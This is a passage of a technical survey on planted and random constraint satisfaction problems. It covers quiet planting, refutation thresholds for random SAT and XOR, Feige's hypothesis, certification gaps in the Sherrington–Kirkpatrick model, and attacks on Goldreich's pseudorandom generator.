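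Under the rule, a 3-SAT recipe that generates only clauses the planted assignment satisfies must either leak information through single literals or pairs, or produce linear equations. If single literals and pairs show no correlation, each pattern must have probability $(1 + \rho_3\, y_1y_2y_3)/8$ for some number $\rho_3$. The all-false pattern then has probability zero only if $\rho_3 = 1$, which gives 3-XOR.

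Longer clauses can hide the assignment better. Feldman and colleagues give a 4-SAT recipe in which clauses have one, two, three or four true literals with probabilities $3/8$, $3/8$, $1/8$ and $1/8$. Each literal is true half the time, and any two literals in a clause agree half the time, but the truth values of three literals are correlated. The known methods therefore need about $n^{3/2}$ clauses, even though the clauses are not XOR constraints. Similar recipes for larger clause lengths $q$ reach $r = q-1$.

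Feldman and colleagues conjecture that if a fixed fraction of the clauses are replaced by null ones, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planting with fewer than about $n^{r/2}$ clauses. An earlier version of the conjecture did not include this noise and relied on an algebraic condition on the recipe, meant to exclude Gaussian elimination. Applebaum and Lovett refuted that version with an algorithm that fixes some variables and then applies elimination. The noise is a drawback for benchmarks, because the planted assignment violates each null clause with probability $2^{-q}$, so the formula may no longer have a solution.

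### When no test can detect the planting

The recipes above hide an assignment from fast algorithms, while *quiet planting* in the strict sense hides it from every test, however slow. Juels and Peinado had earlier used the idea for cliques slightly larger than $\log_2 n$, since null graphs contain many cliques of that size.

*Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, 2008) explains the general principle with a table that has a row for every assignment and a column for every instance. An entry is 1 if the assignment solves the instance and 0 otherwise. Drawing a null instance and then one of its solutions means picking a random column and then a random 1 in it. Planting means picking a random row and then a random 1 in it. The two procedures produce the same distribution if every row has the same number of 1s and so does every column. Symmetry usually makes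 the row counts equal, but the column counts differ because some instances have more solutions than others.

Let $Z(G)$ be the number of solutions of an instance $G$. If the rows are balanced, planting produces $G$ with probability

$$\Pr_{\text{planted}}[G] = \Pr_{\text{null}}[G]\cdot\frac{Z(G)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[Z]} .$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, so the planting is quiet if $Z$ rarely strays far from its mean. The usual way to prove this is the *second-moment method*. If $\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[Z^2] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[Z]^2$ for a constant $C$, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any set $A$ of instances,

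$$\Pr_{\text{planted}}[A] \le \sqrt{C\,\Pr_{\text{null}}[A]} .$$

Any property whose probability tends to zero under the null distribution then also has probability tending to zero under the planted one. This relation, called *contiguity*, makes strong detection impossible even with unlimited computation, although a test may still do somewhat better than guessing.

XOR constraints are the cleanest example. A system of $m$ independent equations modulo 2 in $n$ variables has exactly $2^{n-m}$ solutions, so the columns are balanced. Random 3-XOR systems almost always have solutions up to about 0.918 equations per variable. With 1,000 variables and 900 equations, a typical system has $2^{100}$ solutions, and planting one of them is undetectable. Above 0.918, a null system almost never has a solution, so Gaussian elimination quickly detects the planting.

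### Colouring and the condensation threshold

Graph colouring also has the necessary symmetry, because no colour is special. The natural way to plant a colouring is to give each vertex one of $c$ colours at random and then place edges only between vertices of different colours. Krzakala and Zdeborová used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to describe what happens as the average degree $d$ grows (*Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, 2009).

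At low degrees, almost all colourings belong to one large connected cluster. At higher degrees, they split into exponentially many separate clusters, and the planted colouring lies in one that looks like all the others. The planted graph remains indistinguishable from a null graph up to the *condensation threshold*, beyond which the planted cluster contains more colourings than all the other clusters together. A test with unlimited time could then detect the planting by counting colourings. At a still higher degree, the other clusters disappear, and a null graph no longer has any colouring with $c$ colours.

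With $c$ colours, message passing finds the planted cluster only when the average degree $d$ exceeds $(c-1)^2$. For large $c$, null graphs stop being colourable at a degree of about $2c\ln c$. With 100 colours, these values are about 9,800 and 920, and no known fast algorithm finds the planted colouring in the wide range between them. Krzakala and Zdeborová tried several algorithms in the corresponding range and could not find solutions in polynomial time. With three colours, the hard range is empty, because message passing starts to work as soon as a separate planted cluster appears.

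They also ran a local-search algorithm on planted and null graphs with five colours and 100,000 vertices, below the colourability threshold, and saw no difference between the two. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) proved that the planted and null models are contiguous for a broad class of symmetric problems, and identified the condensation threshold as the exact point where quiet planting stops working.

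Quiet planting also helps in studying problems with nothing planted in them, because a planted solution is much easier to analyse than a random solution of a null instance. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan used a weaker form of the equivalence, which requires only that $\ln Z$ be close to $\ln \mathbb{E}[Z]$ relative to $n$. They proved that the $c$-colourings of a null graph shatter into exponentially many distant clusters between degrees of about $c\ln c$ and $2c\ln c$. The best known algorithms stop finding colourings at about $c\ln c$. But shattering does not always imply hardness, because the solutions of XOR systems also shatter and Gaussian elimination still finds them.

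### Why SAT needs different weights

Ordinary SAT lacks the symmetry of colouring. In a null formula, some variables happen to appear negated more often than unnegated, or the reverse, and more uneven formulas tend to have more solutions. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan note that $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2$ by an exponential factor at every density. The simple recipe picks formulas in proportion to $Z$, so it favours uneven ones, which is the same bias that makes $4/7$ of the literals true.

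Krzakala and colleagues hide the planted solution by giving solutions different weights. Each clause with $t$ true literals multiplies a solution's weight by $w^t$, where $w < 1$ satisfies $(1+w)^{q-1}(1-w) = 1$. This choice makes a literal in a planted clause equally likely to be true or false. For 3-SAT, $w$ is 0.618, and all three literals are true in 7.3% of the planted clauses. The weighted count of solutions then stays close to its mean up to a condensation threshold. Below that threshold, the method produces a typical null formula together with one of its solutions. The solution itself is not typical, because the weights favour assignments with fewer true literals per clause.

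| Literals per clause | Null formulas have solutions up to | Second-moment proof works up to | Planting quiet up to | Message passing works from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.27 | 2.57 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 9.93 | 7.31 | 8.40 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 21.12 | 17.62 | 19.30 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 43.4 | 39.03 | 41.3 | 111.1 |

Densities are in clauses per variable. For 3-SAT with these weights, message passing works as soon as the planting stops being quiet. Longer clauses have a hard range between the density where the planting stops being quiet and the density where message passing starts to work, but this range ends at a fixed number of clauses per variable because pairs of literals remain correlated. Feldman and colleagues point out that the physicists' condition for quiet planting is exactly $r \ge 2$. A recipe needs $r \ge 3$ for the hard range to extend to a number of clauses that grows as a higher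 power of $n$.

The last two columns rest on non-rigorous physics calculations. Some predictions of this kind have since been proved. *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) shows that for all sufficiently large $q$, null formulas have a sharp satisfiability threshold at the density physicists predicted. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists work on limiting thresholds for random SAT.

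Kızıldağ (2025), in *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property*, located the exact density at which a geometric obstacle to algorithms appears in random SAT. The obstacle restricts how groups of near-optimal assignments can overlap, and it rules out a broad class of algorithms whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

### Solvers on planted formulas

*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) had already tested solvers on 3-SAT formulas with the weights $w^t$. At the balanced value, $w = 0.618$, the formulas were about as hard as null formulas for the backtracking solver zChaff. Survey propagation, a message-passing solver, failed on balanced formulas with 10,000 variables above 4.25 clauses per variable, as it does on null ones. It succeeded up to 5.6 with the simple recipe and up to about 4.8 when both an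 assignment and its opposite were hidden. At 5.5 clauses per variable, WalkSAT's running time was polynomial for those two recipes but exponential for the balanced one.

But these results do not establish that the balanced formulas are hard. Krzakala and colleagues calculated that message passing that uses the recipe's weights should pick up the planted assignment from 2.99 clauses per variable, well below the density of 5.5 at which WalkSAT struggled. Solvers designed for ordinary formulas do not use those weights.

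Jia and colleagues also tried smaller values of $w$, which bias the literals against the hidden assignment. WalkSAT did even worse on these "deceptive" formulas. With $w = 0.4$ and more than about five clauses per variable, it could not solve formulas with only 200 variables within 100 million flips. However, someone who knows how the formulas are generated can exploit the bias. At $w = 0.3$, a literal agrees with the hidden assignment only 42% of the time, so reversing the majority vote recovers the assignment once there are enough clauses. In Feldman and colleagues' terms, $r$ is 1 again.

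A benchmark may also need several planted solutions, for example to test a solver on solutions that are far apart. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gave the first method that plants more than two solutions with any chosen pattern of differences and has a statistical query lower bound. Earlier methods chose the negations independently of which variables appeared in the clause, which rules out a second planted solution that differs from the first in exactly $q$ variables.

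The new method uses an error-correcting code to choose sets of positions in each clause. With seven literals per clause, a standard code provides three sets of four positions. The method chooses the negations in the first set so that at least four of the seven planted solutions make an odd number of that set's literals true, which satisfies the clause for those solutions. The negations in the second set do the same for at least two of the other three solutions, and those in the third set do it for any solution that remains. The code keeps the sets independent enough that the negations on any three positions look random, so $r = 4$ and the lower bound applies up to about $n^2$ clauses. A single solution planted with a parity constraint on all seven literals would have $r = 7$ and stay hidden up to about $n^{3.5}$ clauses, so planting extra solutions makes detection easier.

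In one programme, the US defence research agency DARPA used formulas of this kind to test solvers inspired by quantum algorithms. Ahmadi and colleagues report that these formulas were among the most challenging in the project. Methods based on Gaussian elimination still solve them unless the designer adds a little noise.

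## Proving that a random formula has no solution

A random 3-SAT formula with a million variables and 100 million clauses almost certainly has no solution, because it is far above the satisfiability threshold. But no known fast algorithm can prove that it has none. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the known fast refutation algorithms need about a billion clauses. By contrast, if someone plants an assignment in a formula of this size with the simple recipe, a majority vote recovers nearly all of it.

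### Why refuting is harder than detecting

A refuter must never declare a satisfiable formula unsolvable, so it works as a detector for every planting recipe, including the quietest. An ordinary detector only has to work for one recipe. For example, counting negations detects the simple recipe, but some satisfiable formulas have balanced counts, and an algorithm that declared them unsolvable on that basis would be wrong. Nobody knows a general way to turn a detector into a refuter.

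No formal reduction connects refuting null formulas to finding planted assignments. Anderson, Manohar and Xu (2026) point out in *Certifiable Near-Optimality* that the known algorithms for the two tasks still look alike and need nearly the same number of constraints.

Refutations also differ in strength. A *weak* refutation proves that no assignment satisfies every constraint, while a *strong* one proves that no assignment does noticeably better than a random guess, which satisfies 7/8 of the clauses in 3-SAT and half of the equations in XOR. The difference is large for XOR, where Gaussian elimination gives a weak refutation as soon as the equations contradict each other but can't rule out an assignment that satisfies 99% of them. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016) note in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* that even the easier task of detecting a planted XOR solution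 with a few corrupted equations has no known fast algorithm below about $n^{q/2}$ equations.

### Refuting 4-XOR with a matrix

Strong refutation is simplest for equations in four variables. Let each variable be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each equation have the form $x_ax_bx_cx_d = s$, where a coin flip decides the sign $s$. An equation contributes $+1$ to the sum below if $x$ satisfies it and $-1$ if not, so the share that $x$ satisfies is

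$$\mathrm{Val}(x) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{\text{equations}} s\,x_ax_bx_cx_d .$$

Now build a matrix $M$ with $n^2$ rows and $n^2$ columns, one for each ordered pair of variables. For each equation, write $s$ in row $(a,b)$ and column $(c,d)$, and leave zeros everywhere else. Let $y$ be the list of all $n^2$ products $x_ax_b$. The sum is then $y^\top My$. Every entry of $y$ is $\pm1$, so $y$ has squared length $n^2$, and $y^\top My$ is at most $n^2$ times the norm $\|M\|$, the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Hence

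$$\mathrm{Val}(x) \le \frac12 + \frac{n^2\,\|M\|}{2m}\quad\text{for every } x.$$

This inequality holds for any equations, so a refuter that computes the right-hand side is never wrong. Randomness is needed only to make the bound small. When each row contains many more than $\log n$ entries, random signs give $\|M\| \approx 2\sqrt m/n$, and the bound becomes $1/2 + n/\sqrt m$.

With 1,000 variables and 100 million equations, the matrix certifies that no assignment satisfies more than about 60% of the equations. A count over all $2^{1000}$ assignments shows that the true maximum is at most 50.2%. With 4 million equations or fewer, the matrix bound is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out, even though with only 100,000 equations every assignment already satisfies less than 56% of them.

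A planted solution becomes detectable in the same matrix $M$ at the same value of $m$. The vector $y$ of the solution's products satisfies $y^\top My = m$, so $\|M\|$ is at least $m/n^2$, which exceeds the noise level $2\sqrt m/n$ once $m$ passes $4n^2$.

For any even $q$, the same construction uses a matrix with $n^{q/2}$ rows and needs about $n^{q/2}$ equations. Odd $q$ is harder because an odd number of variables doesn't split into two equal halves. For 3-XOR, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, group the equations by their last variable and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In effect, this multiplies pairs of equations that share a variable. The shared variable cancels, since its square is 1, and leaves an equation in four variables. There are about $m^2/n$ such pairs, and the method needs about $n^2$ of them, so $m$ must be about $n^{1.5}$. The products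 reuse the same signs, so bounding the norm is harder than in the even case. Barak and Moitra had published essentially the same XOR result shortly before.

### From equations to clauses

Let $y_1,y_2,y_3$ now be $+1$ for each true literal of a 3-SAT clause and $-1$ for each false one. The clause fails only if all three are $-1$, so the following expression is 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 otherwise:

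$$\frac78 + \frac{y_1+y_2+y_3}{8} - \frac{y_1y_2+y_1y_3+y_2y_3}{8} + \frac{y_1y_2y_3}{8}.$$

If a refuter can certify that, for every assignment, the single literals and the products of pairs and triples of literals average close to zero over the clauses, then no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Each of these checks is an XOR problem. Checking the singles and pairs requires only slightly more than $n$ clauses, but checking the triples requires about $n^{1.5}$.

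With fewer clauses, the refuter cannot rule out that $y_1y_2y_3 = 1$ in every clause, which would bring the total to exactly 1. The 3-XOR planting recipe produces this case by giving every clause an odd number of true literals. The recipe that hides an assignment best therefore also describes the case that prevents refutation.

Practical SAT solvers help little here. Most of them produce proofs in a system called resolution, and Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed that when $m$ is below $n^{1.5-\varepsilon}$, such proofs have size exponential in a power of $n$.

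### Feige's hypothesis

In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesized that for every small $\delta > 0$ and every large enough constant $\Delta$, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random 3-SAT formulas with $\Delta n$ clauses, that at most a fraction $1-\delta$ of the clauses can be satisfied at once. The true maximum is close to 7/8, so the algorithm would only have to prove a much weaker bound than the true one.

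Feige wanted to use the hypothesis on problems about which ordinary NP-hardness proofs had shown little. One is min-bisection, where the goal is to divide a graph into equal halves while cutting as few edges as possible. Another is finding the densest subgraph on a given number of vertices. Feige's reductions turn a formula into a graph whose best solution is good if some assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses, and poor if the formula is random. An approximation algorithm's guarantee holds for every input, so running a good enough one on the graph of a random formula would bound the best solution and prove that the formula is far from satisfiable. If the hypothesis holds, no such algorithm exists. Several later papers extended these results to other problems.

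Hardness of refutation is a safer assumption than hardness of detection, because it follows from hardness of detection and might hold even if detection is easy. The hypothesis is also far from what known algorithms can do, since they need about $\sqrt n$ clauses per variable and the hypothesis concerns a constant number. Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017), in *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*, remark that nobody had a heuristic refuter even at $n^{0.49}$ clauses per variable.

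### Short proofs that are hard to find

A formula can have a short proof of unsatisfiability that no known algorithm finds quickly. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed in 2006 that random 3-SAT formulas have short proofs from about $n^{1.4}$ clauses upwards, while known fast algorithms need $n^{1.5}$ clauses to find one.

The proof starts with the fast checks on single literals and pairs. These imply that any assignment satisfying all the clauses would make an odd number of literals true in all but about $\sqrt{nm}$ of the clauses, so it would nearly solve the corresponding 3-XOR system. The rest of the proof shows that no assignment comes that close to solving it.

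The proof uses small groups of clauses in which every variable appears an even number of times. Multiplying the XOR equations in such a group cancels all the variables and leaves $1 = 1$ or $1 = -1$. If it leaves $1 = -1$, every assignment violates at least one equation in the group. If each group has $g$ clauses and the groups barely overlap, about $m/g$ of them fit into the formula, and every assignment violates at least that many equations. This contradicts the earlier limit of $\sqrt{nm}$ if $g$ is below about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

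By a rough count, the groups first appear at a size of about $n^3/m^2$. Setting this size equal to $\sqrt{m/n}$ gives $m = n^{1.4}$. For a million variables, ignoring constants, that means about 250 million clauses and groups of 16. Anyone can quickly check a list of the groups, but finding them without a list means searching among about $10^{121}$ sets of 16 clauses.

Bogdanov and Trevisan describe the method as a nondeterministic refuter, meaning it is fast only if it is allowed to guess the proof. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) separates these "existential" refutations from efficient ones in its table of known results.

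A refuter may not need to find the groups. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) considers the statement that no formula both has a satisfying assignment and nearly contradicts its XOR system in this way. Some proof systems have *feasible interpolation*, which means that a short proof that two properties exclude each other yields a fast algorithm for telling which one fails. A short proof of the statement in such a system would give a polynomial-time refuter that works at $n^{1.4}$ clauses without constructing a witness.

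The exponent 1.4 may not be the natural limit either. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses a non-rigorous calculation to predict that witnesses of this general kind exist above 19 clauses per variable, but says they are probably very difficult to construct.

### How the predicate sets the threshold

The refuter for 3-SAT could go no further because there is a distribution over satisfying patterns in which any two literals look like independent fair coin flips. Allen and colleagues generalized this to every predicate. A distribution is *$t$-wise uniform* if any $t$ of its positions look like independent fair coin flips. Let $t \ge 2$ be the smallest integer for which no $t$-wise uniform distribution produces only satisfying patterns. Then $n^{t/2}$ random constraints, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a fast refutation.

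| Each constraint requires | $t$ | Constraints needed |
|---|---|---|
| exactly half of its literals true, for any even $q$ | 2 | $n$ |
| at least one of three literals true (3-SAT) | 3 | $n^{1.5}$ |
| at least one of $q$ literals true ($q$-SAT, $q\ge 3$) | $q$ | $n^{q/2}$ |

The first row doesn't depend on the length of the constraints. If exactly five of ten literals are true, two literals chosen at random from the ten agree with probability 4/9. Independent, unbiased literals would agree with probability 1/2, so a check on pairs is enough to detect the contradiction.

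The rule disproved assumptions that other researchers were using. In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had derived the hardness of several learning problems, including learning logical formulas built as an OR of ANDs, from the assumption that certain predicates stay hard to refute with any polynomial number of constraints. They required these predicates to support pairwise uniform distributions. Allen and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because one of the families supports no 4-wise uniform distribution and can therefore be refuted with about $n^2$ constraints, however long the constraints are. Later work recovered most of the learning results from assumptions about $q$-SAT and $q$-XOR, whose refutation thresholds grow with $q$.

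Kothari and colleagues proved that SoS programs can't beat the rule. For 3-SAT with $\Delta$ clauses per variable, SoS fails at degrees up to about $n/(\Delta^2\log\Delta)$. Apart from the logarithm, this is the size of the smallest contradictory groups of clauses. The bound falls to a constant only when $\Delta$ reaches about $\sqrt n$. In the example with 100 clauses per variable, the bound is about 20, ignoring constants, and a program of that degree would have a matrix with around $10^{60}$ rows. An earlier theorem of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer extends the bound to every semidefinite relaxation of polynomial size.

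Stronger refutations can need more constraints. Suppose each constraint asks for a majority of 25 literals to be true. By Allen and colleagues' results, about $n$ constraints are enough to certify that no assignment satisfies much more than 96% of them. About $n^2$ constraints lower this limit to 90%, and about $n^{12.5}$ bring it close to 50%, the share that a random assignment satisfies. Kothari and colleagues' lower bounds also cover how the number of constraints depends on the refutation's strength.

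A refuter can also make up for missing constraints with time. Raghavendra and colleagues strongly refute random $q$-XOR with about

$$m = n^{1+(q/2-1)(1-\delta)}$$

equations in time $\exp(\tilde O(n^\delta))$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors and $\delta$ can be anything from 0 up to 1. The 4-XOR matrix is wasteful because the vector it stretches most is usually not a list of products $x_ax_b$. Their larger matrices exploit the symmetry that such lists must have, and later refuters use a related construction called the Kikuchi matrix. For $q = 3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the formula gives $n^{1.4}$ equations and time $\exp(\tilde O(n^{0.2}))$, which is about what an exhaustive search for Feige, Kim and Ofek's groups would take.

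Up to lower-order factors, this trade-off is the best that SoS can achieve. Other methods can do better at constant density, since an October 2026 algorithm counts a formula's satisfying assignments in time $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. However, Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that the algorithm's proof guarantees no speed-up for any formula small enough to write down. The algorithm does not contradict Feige's hypothesis, which concerns polynomial time.

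### Constraints without negations, and quantum constraints

All of these refuters relied on random negations, which make every assignment look balanced. Many natural problems have no negations, including graph colouring and the version of satisfiability in which exactly one of three unnegated variables must be true. Allen and colleagues left such problems open in 2015.

In *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals*, Chan, d'Orsi and Xu (2026) found the condition that replaces uniformity. The positions of a constraint only have to look like independent draws from some common distribution, which may be biased, rather than like fair coins. In the one-in-three problem, each variable would have to be true a third of the time, so two independent variables would both be true a ninth of the time. The constraint never allows two true variables, so a linear number of constraints is enough for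 a refutation. Colouring with a fixed number of colours is similar, because two independent draws would sometimes give neighbours the same colour. For constraints that permit independence among any $t-1$ positions but not among $t$, the threshold is again about $n^{t/2}$, with matching SoS lower bounds.

*Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) began the corresponding study for constraints on the order of items, such as those in scheduling.

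*Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm that refutes random quantum 3-SAT instances with a constant number of clauses per variable. Each quantum clause forbids one direction in the eight-dimensional space of states of three quantum bits, instead of one of eight patterns. Each clause still has solutions in which any two quantum bits look completely random, so the classical rule would wrongly suggest a threshold near $n^{1.5}$ clauses.

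The argument uses pairs of clauses that share exactly one quantum bit. If the forbidden directions are suitably placed, the two clauses don't commute, and no state that looks random on every pair of quantum bits can come close to satisfying both. A random instance contains enough of these clause pairs to force a fixed fraction of the clauses to be violated, so the quantum analogue of Feige's hypothesis is false. Classical clauses create no such conflict, so the argument doesn't apply to the original hypothesis, which remains open. Pairwise randomness is therefore an obstacle to refutation only in combination with other features of the problem.

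### Good solutions without proof that they are good

In a random 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and many clauses per variable, a random assignment satisfies about 7/8 of the clauses, and no assignment does much better. A nearly optimal assignment is therefore trivial to find, but known methods can prove that it is nearly optimal only when the formula has at least about $n^{1.5}$ clauses.

The *Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* from statistical physics has a similar gap, and the numbers are known exactly. Each pair in a group of $n$ people has a random score, positive or negative, and the task is to split the people into two camps so that high scores fall within camps and low ones between them. Formally, $W$ is a symmetric matrix of normally distributed scores with variance $1/n$, and the goal is to maximise $x^\top Wx$ over vectors whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt n$. For large $n$ the maximum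 is about 1.526.

The largest eigenvalue of $W$ is about 2, and $x$ has length 1, so 2 is a certified upper bound. Assigning people to camps by the signs of the top eigenvector gives a value of $4/\pi \approx 1.273$. Andrea Montanari's 2018 message-passing algorithm gets arbitrarily close to 1.526, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. There has been no comparable improvement in the certified upper bound, and *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) gives evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm certifies any bound below 2.

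Their argument relies on planting a solution quietly, which means finding a distribution of matrices whose maximum is close to 2 but which fast algorithms can't tell from $W$. An algorithm that certified a bound below 2 on null matrices would then detect the planting. Wein points out that arguments of this kind can use any planted distribution, so it makes sense to look for the one that is hardest to detect.

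Bandeira and colleagues plant a random camp vector $x$ in $W$ without changing the eigenvalues. They take the eigenvectors for the top small fraction $\delta$ of eigenvalues, all close to 2, and rotate them so that their span nearly contains $x$. This makes $x^\top Wx$ close to 2. The more obvious planting, adding $2xx^\top$ to $W$, would be detectable because it raises the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 2.5.

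Detecting this means deciding whether a subspace of dimension $\delta n$ nearly contains a vector $x$ with entries $\pm1/\sqrt n$. In terms of the perpendicular subspace, this is the hidden-direction problem from principal component analysis, except that the variance along the hidden direction is reduced instead of increased. The solver has $N = (1-\delta)n$ random points whose variance along $x$ is $1+\beta$, with $\beta$ close to $-1$. The standard eigenvalue test needs $\beta^2 > n/N$, but it narrowly fails here because $n/N$ is slightly above 1 and $\beta^2$ is at most 1. Bandeira and colleagues calculated that low-degree polynomials fail as well.

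Their conclusion depends on the low-degree prediction being right for this problem. Sum-of-squares (SoS) lower bounds support it without that assumption, but only for SoS algorithms. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Kunisky and Bandeira, 2019) proves that degree-4 SoS cannot certify an upper bound below 2, and *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) proves the same up to degree $n^\delta$ for some small constant $\delta$.

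The gap also explains why convex programs do poorly at *finding* good camps. The value of a convex relaxation is always a certified upper bound, so solving one involves the harder task of certification even when no proof is needed. Message passing avoids this problem because it produces no certificate.

Anderson and colleagues observe that, when constraints are plentiful, most known algorithms for random constraint problems can output an assignment together with a proof that it is nearly optimal, whether or not the instance has a planted solution. They extend this to instances in which the variables in each constraint are random but an adversary sets all the negations after seeing them. With somewhat more than $(n/\ell)^{q/2}\ell$ constraints, their algorithm runs in time $n^{O(\ell)}$, and the value of its assignment is within about $1/\sqrt\ell$ of the upper bound it certifies. Earlier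 work had handled the opposite case, with adversarial variables and random negations. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the hardest instances require variables and negations chosen to work together, and that randomising either one makes the problem much easier.

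## Goldreich's pseudorandom generator

Cryptographers design some planted problems, and Goldreich (2000) proposed one of the simplest in *Candidate One-Way Functions Based on Expander Graphs*. The construction starts with a secret *seed* of $n$ random bits and a public list of small groups of seed positions. A fixed public rule, the *predicate*, turns the bits in each group into one output bit.

Goldreich wanted a *one-way function*, meaning that nobody can work back from the output to a seed that produces it. The proposed function had as many output bits as seed bits, groups of 7 to 16 positions, and a randomly chosen predicate stored as a look-up table. Goldreich thought inverting the function might take more than $2^{100}$ steps for seeds of only a couple of hundred bits.

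The groups should *expand*, which means that any moderately large collection of them covers many more positions than it has groups. Expansion protects against a natural attack that reads the outputs one at a time and lists every partial seed that fits them so far. After $i$ outputs that involve $u$ seed bits, the list has about $2^{u-i}$ entries, so expansion makes it long. With a 256-bit seed and random groups of 10, the list almost certainly grows to at least $2^{77}$ entries.

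### The seed as a planted assignment

Later researchers, starting with Mossel, Shpilka and Trevisan in 2003, wanted the output to be longer than the seed. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. Each output bit is a constraint on a small group of seed bits, and the seed is a planted assignment that satisfies all the constraints. The solver sees the groups and a string of $m$ bits, which is the generator's output under the planted distribution and coin flips under the null distribution. Breaking the generator is therefore a detection problem, and finding the seed is a recovery problem.

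With unlimited time, detection becomes possible once $m$ exceeds $n$ by a few bits, because $n$-bit seeds can produce at most $2^n$ of the $2^m$ strings of length $m$. If the seed has 1,024 bits and the output 8,192, a random string is a possible output with probability at most $2^{-7168}$.

Detection can need far fewer outputs than recovery. If the predicate is the majority of three bits, two outputs that share a seed bit agree more than half the time. Such a pair appears among about $\sqrt n$ outputs, which are too few to determine $n$ seed bits. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2025) bounds this gap by turning any fast test with advantage $\varepsilon$ on $m$ outputs into a fast algorithm that recovers the seed from about $m(n/\varepsilon)^2$ outputs, with probability of order $\varepsilon$.

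The algorithm picks two seed positions and replaces each occurrence of either one in a group with one of the two at random. If the two seed bits are equal, the outputs still fit the altered groups. If they differ, the outputs fit less well, and the test is slightly less likely to return "planted". Repeating this many times shows which seed bits are equal. Since $m$ is at least $n$, the algorithm needs $n^3$ outputs or more, so the theorem supports only predicates that are still hard to invert at that length, which excludes the most studied predicate.

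### The five-bit predicate

A predicate that only adds bits modulo 2 is useless, because Gaussian elimination recovers the seed. Very small groups fail too. Couteau, Dupin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator*, recount that Cryan and Miltersen ruled out three-bit predicates for $m > 4n$, and that Mossel and colleagues ruled out four-bit predicates for $m > 24n$. Mossel and colleagues then proposed a predicate on five bits:

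$$P_5(x_1,\dots,x_5) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4x_5 \pmod 2 .$$

The product $x_4x_5$ is 1 only if both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the output equals $x_1+x_2+x_3$. The output string therefore gives a list of 3-XOR equations, of which about a quarter are wrong. Plain Gaussian elimination fails because of these errors, since 1,024 equations picked at random are all correct with probability about $10^{-128}$.

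With enough outputs, the errors average out. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard attack that finds two equations sharing two of their three variables. Adding them cancels the shared variables and leaves an equation in two variables. This new equation is correct if the original equations are both right or both wrong, which has probability $9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8$.

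Random groups give about $9m^2/n^2$ such pairs. The attack needs at least a constant number of two-variable equations per seed bit, so $m$ must be at least of order $n^{1.5}$, as in the refutation of 3-XOR. For example, a 1,024-bit seed with 32,768 outputs gives about 9,200 two-variable equations, and each seed bit appears in about 18 of them on average. A semidefinite program then finds an assignment that satisfies many of these equations and resembles the seed, and further steps correct the bits that differ from the seed.

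Several kinds of attack provably fail when $m$ is below $n^{1.5}$. A *linear test* adds a fixed set of output bits modulo 2 and checks whether the sum is biased. Mossel and colleagues showed that no linear test works for $m$ up to $n^{1.25-\varepsilon}$. In 2014, O'Donnell and Witmer extended this to $n^{1.5-\varepsilon}$ and proved that sum-of-squares programs fail over the same range.

### What a predicate must resist

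As in planted constraint problems, if a predicate correlates with the sum of some $c$ of its inputs, about $n^{c/2}$ outputs (or $n\log n$, if that is more) are enough to recover the seed. A predicate is *$t$-resilient* if it has no correlation with any sum of up to $t$ inputs, and $P_5$ is 2-resilient. Goldreich's random predicates usually correlate with the sum of very few inputs, so an output only a constant factor longer than the seed is insecure.

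For a predicate on $q$ bits, the best possible exponent is $\lfloor 2q/3\rfloor/2$. With five bits this equals 1.5, so no other five-bit predicate stays secure for longer outputs than $P_5$. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves that sufficiently resilient predicates are also secure against algorithms with limited memory when the groups and outputs arrive as a stream.

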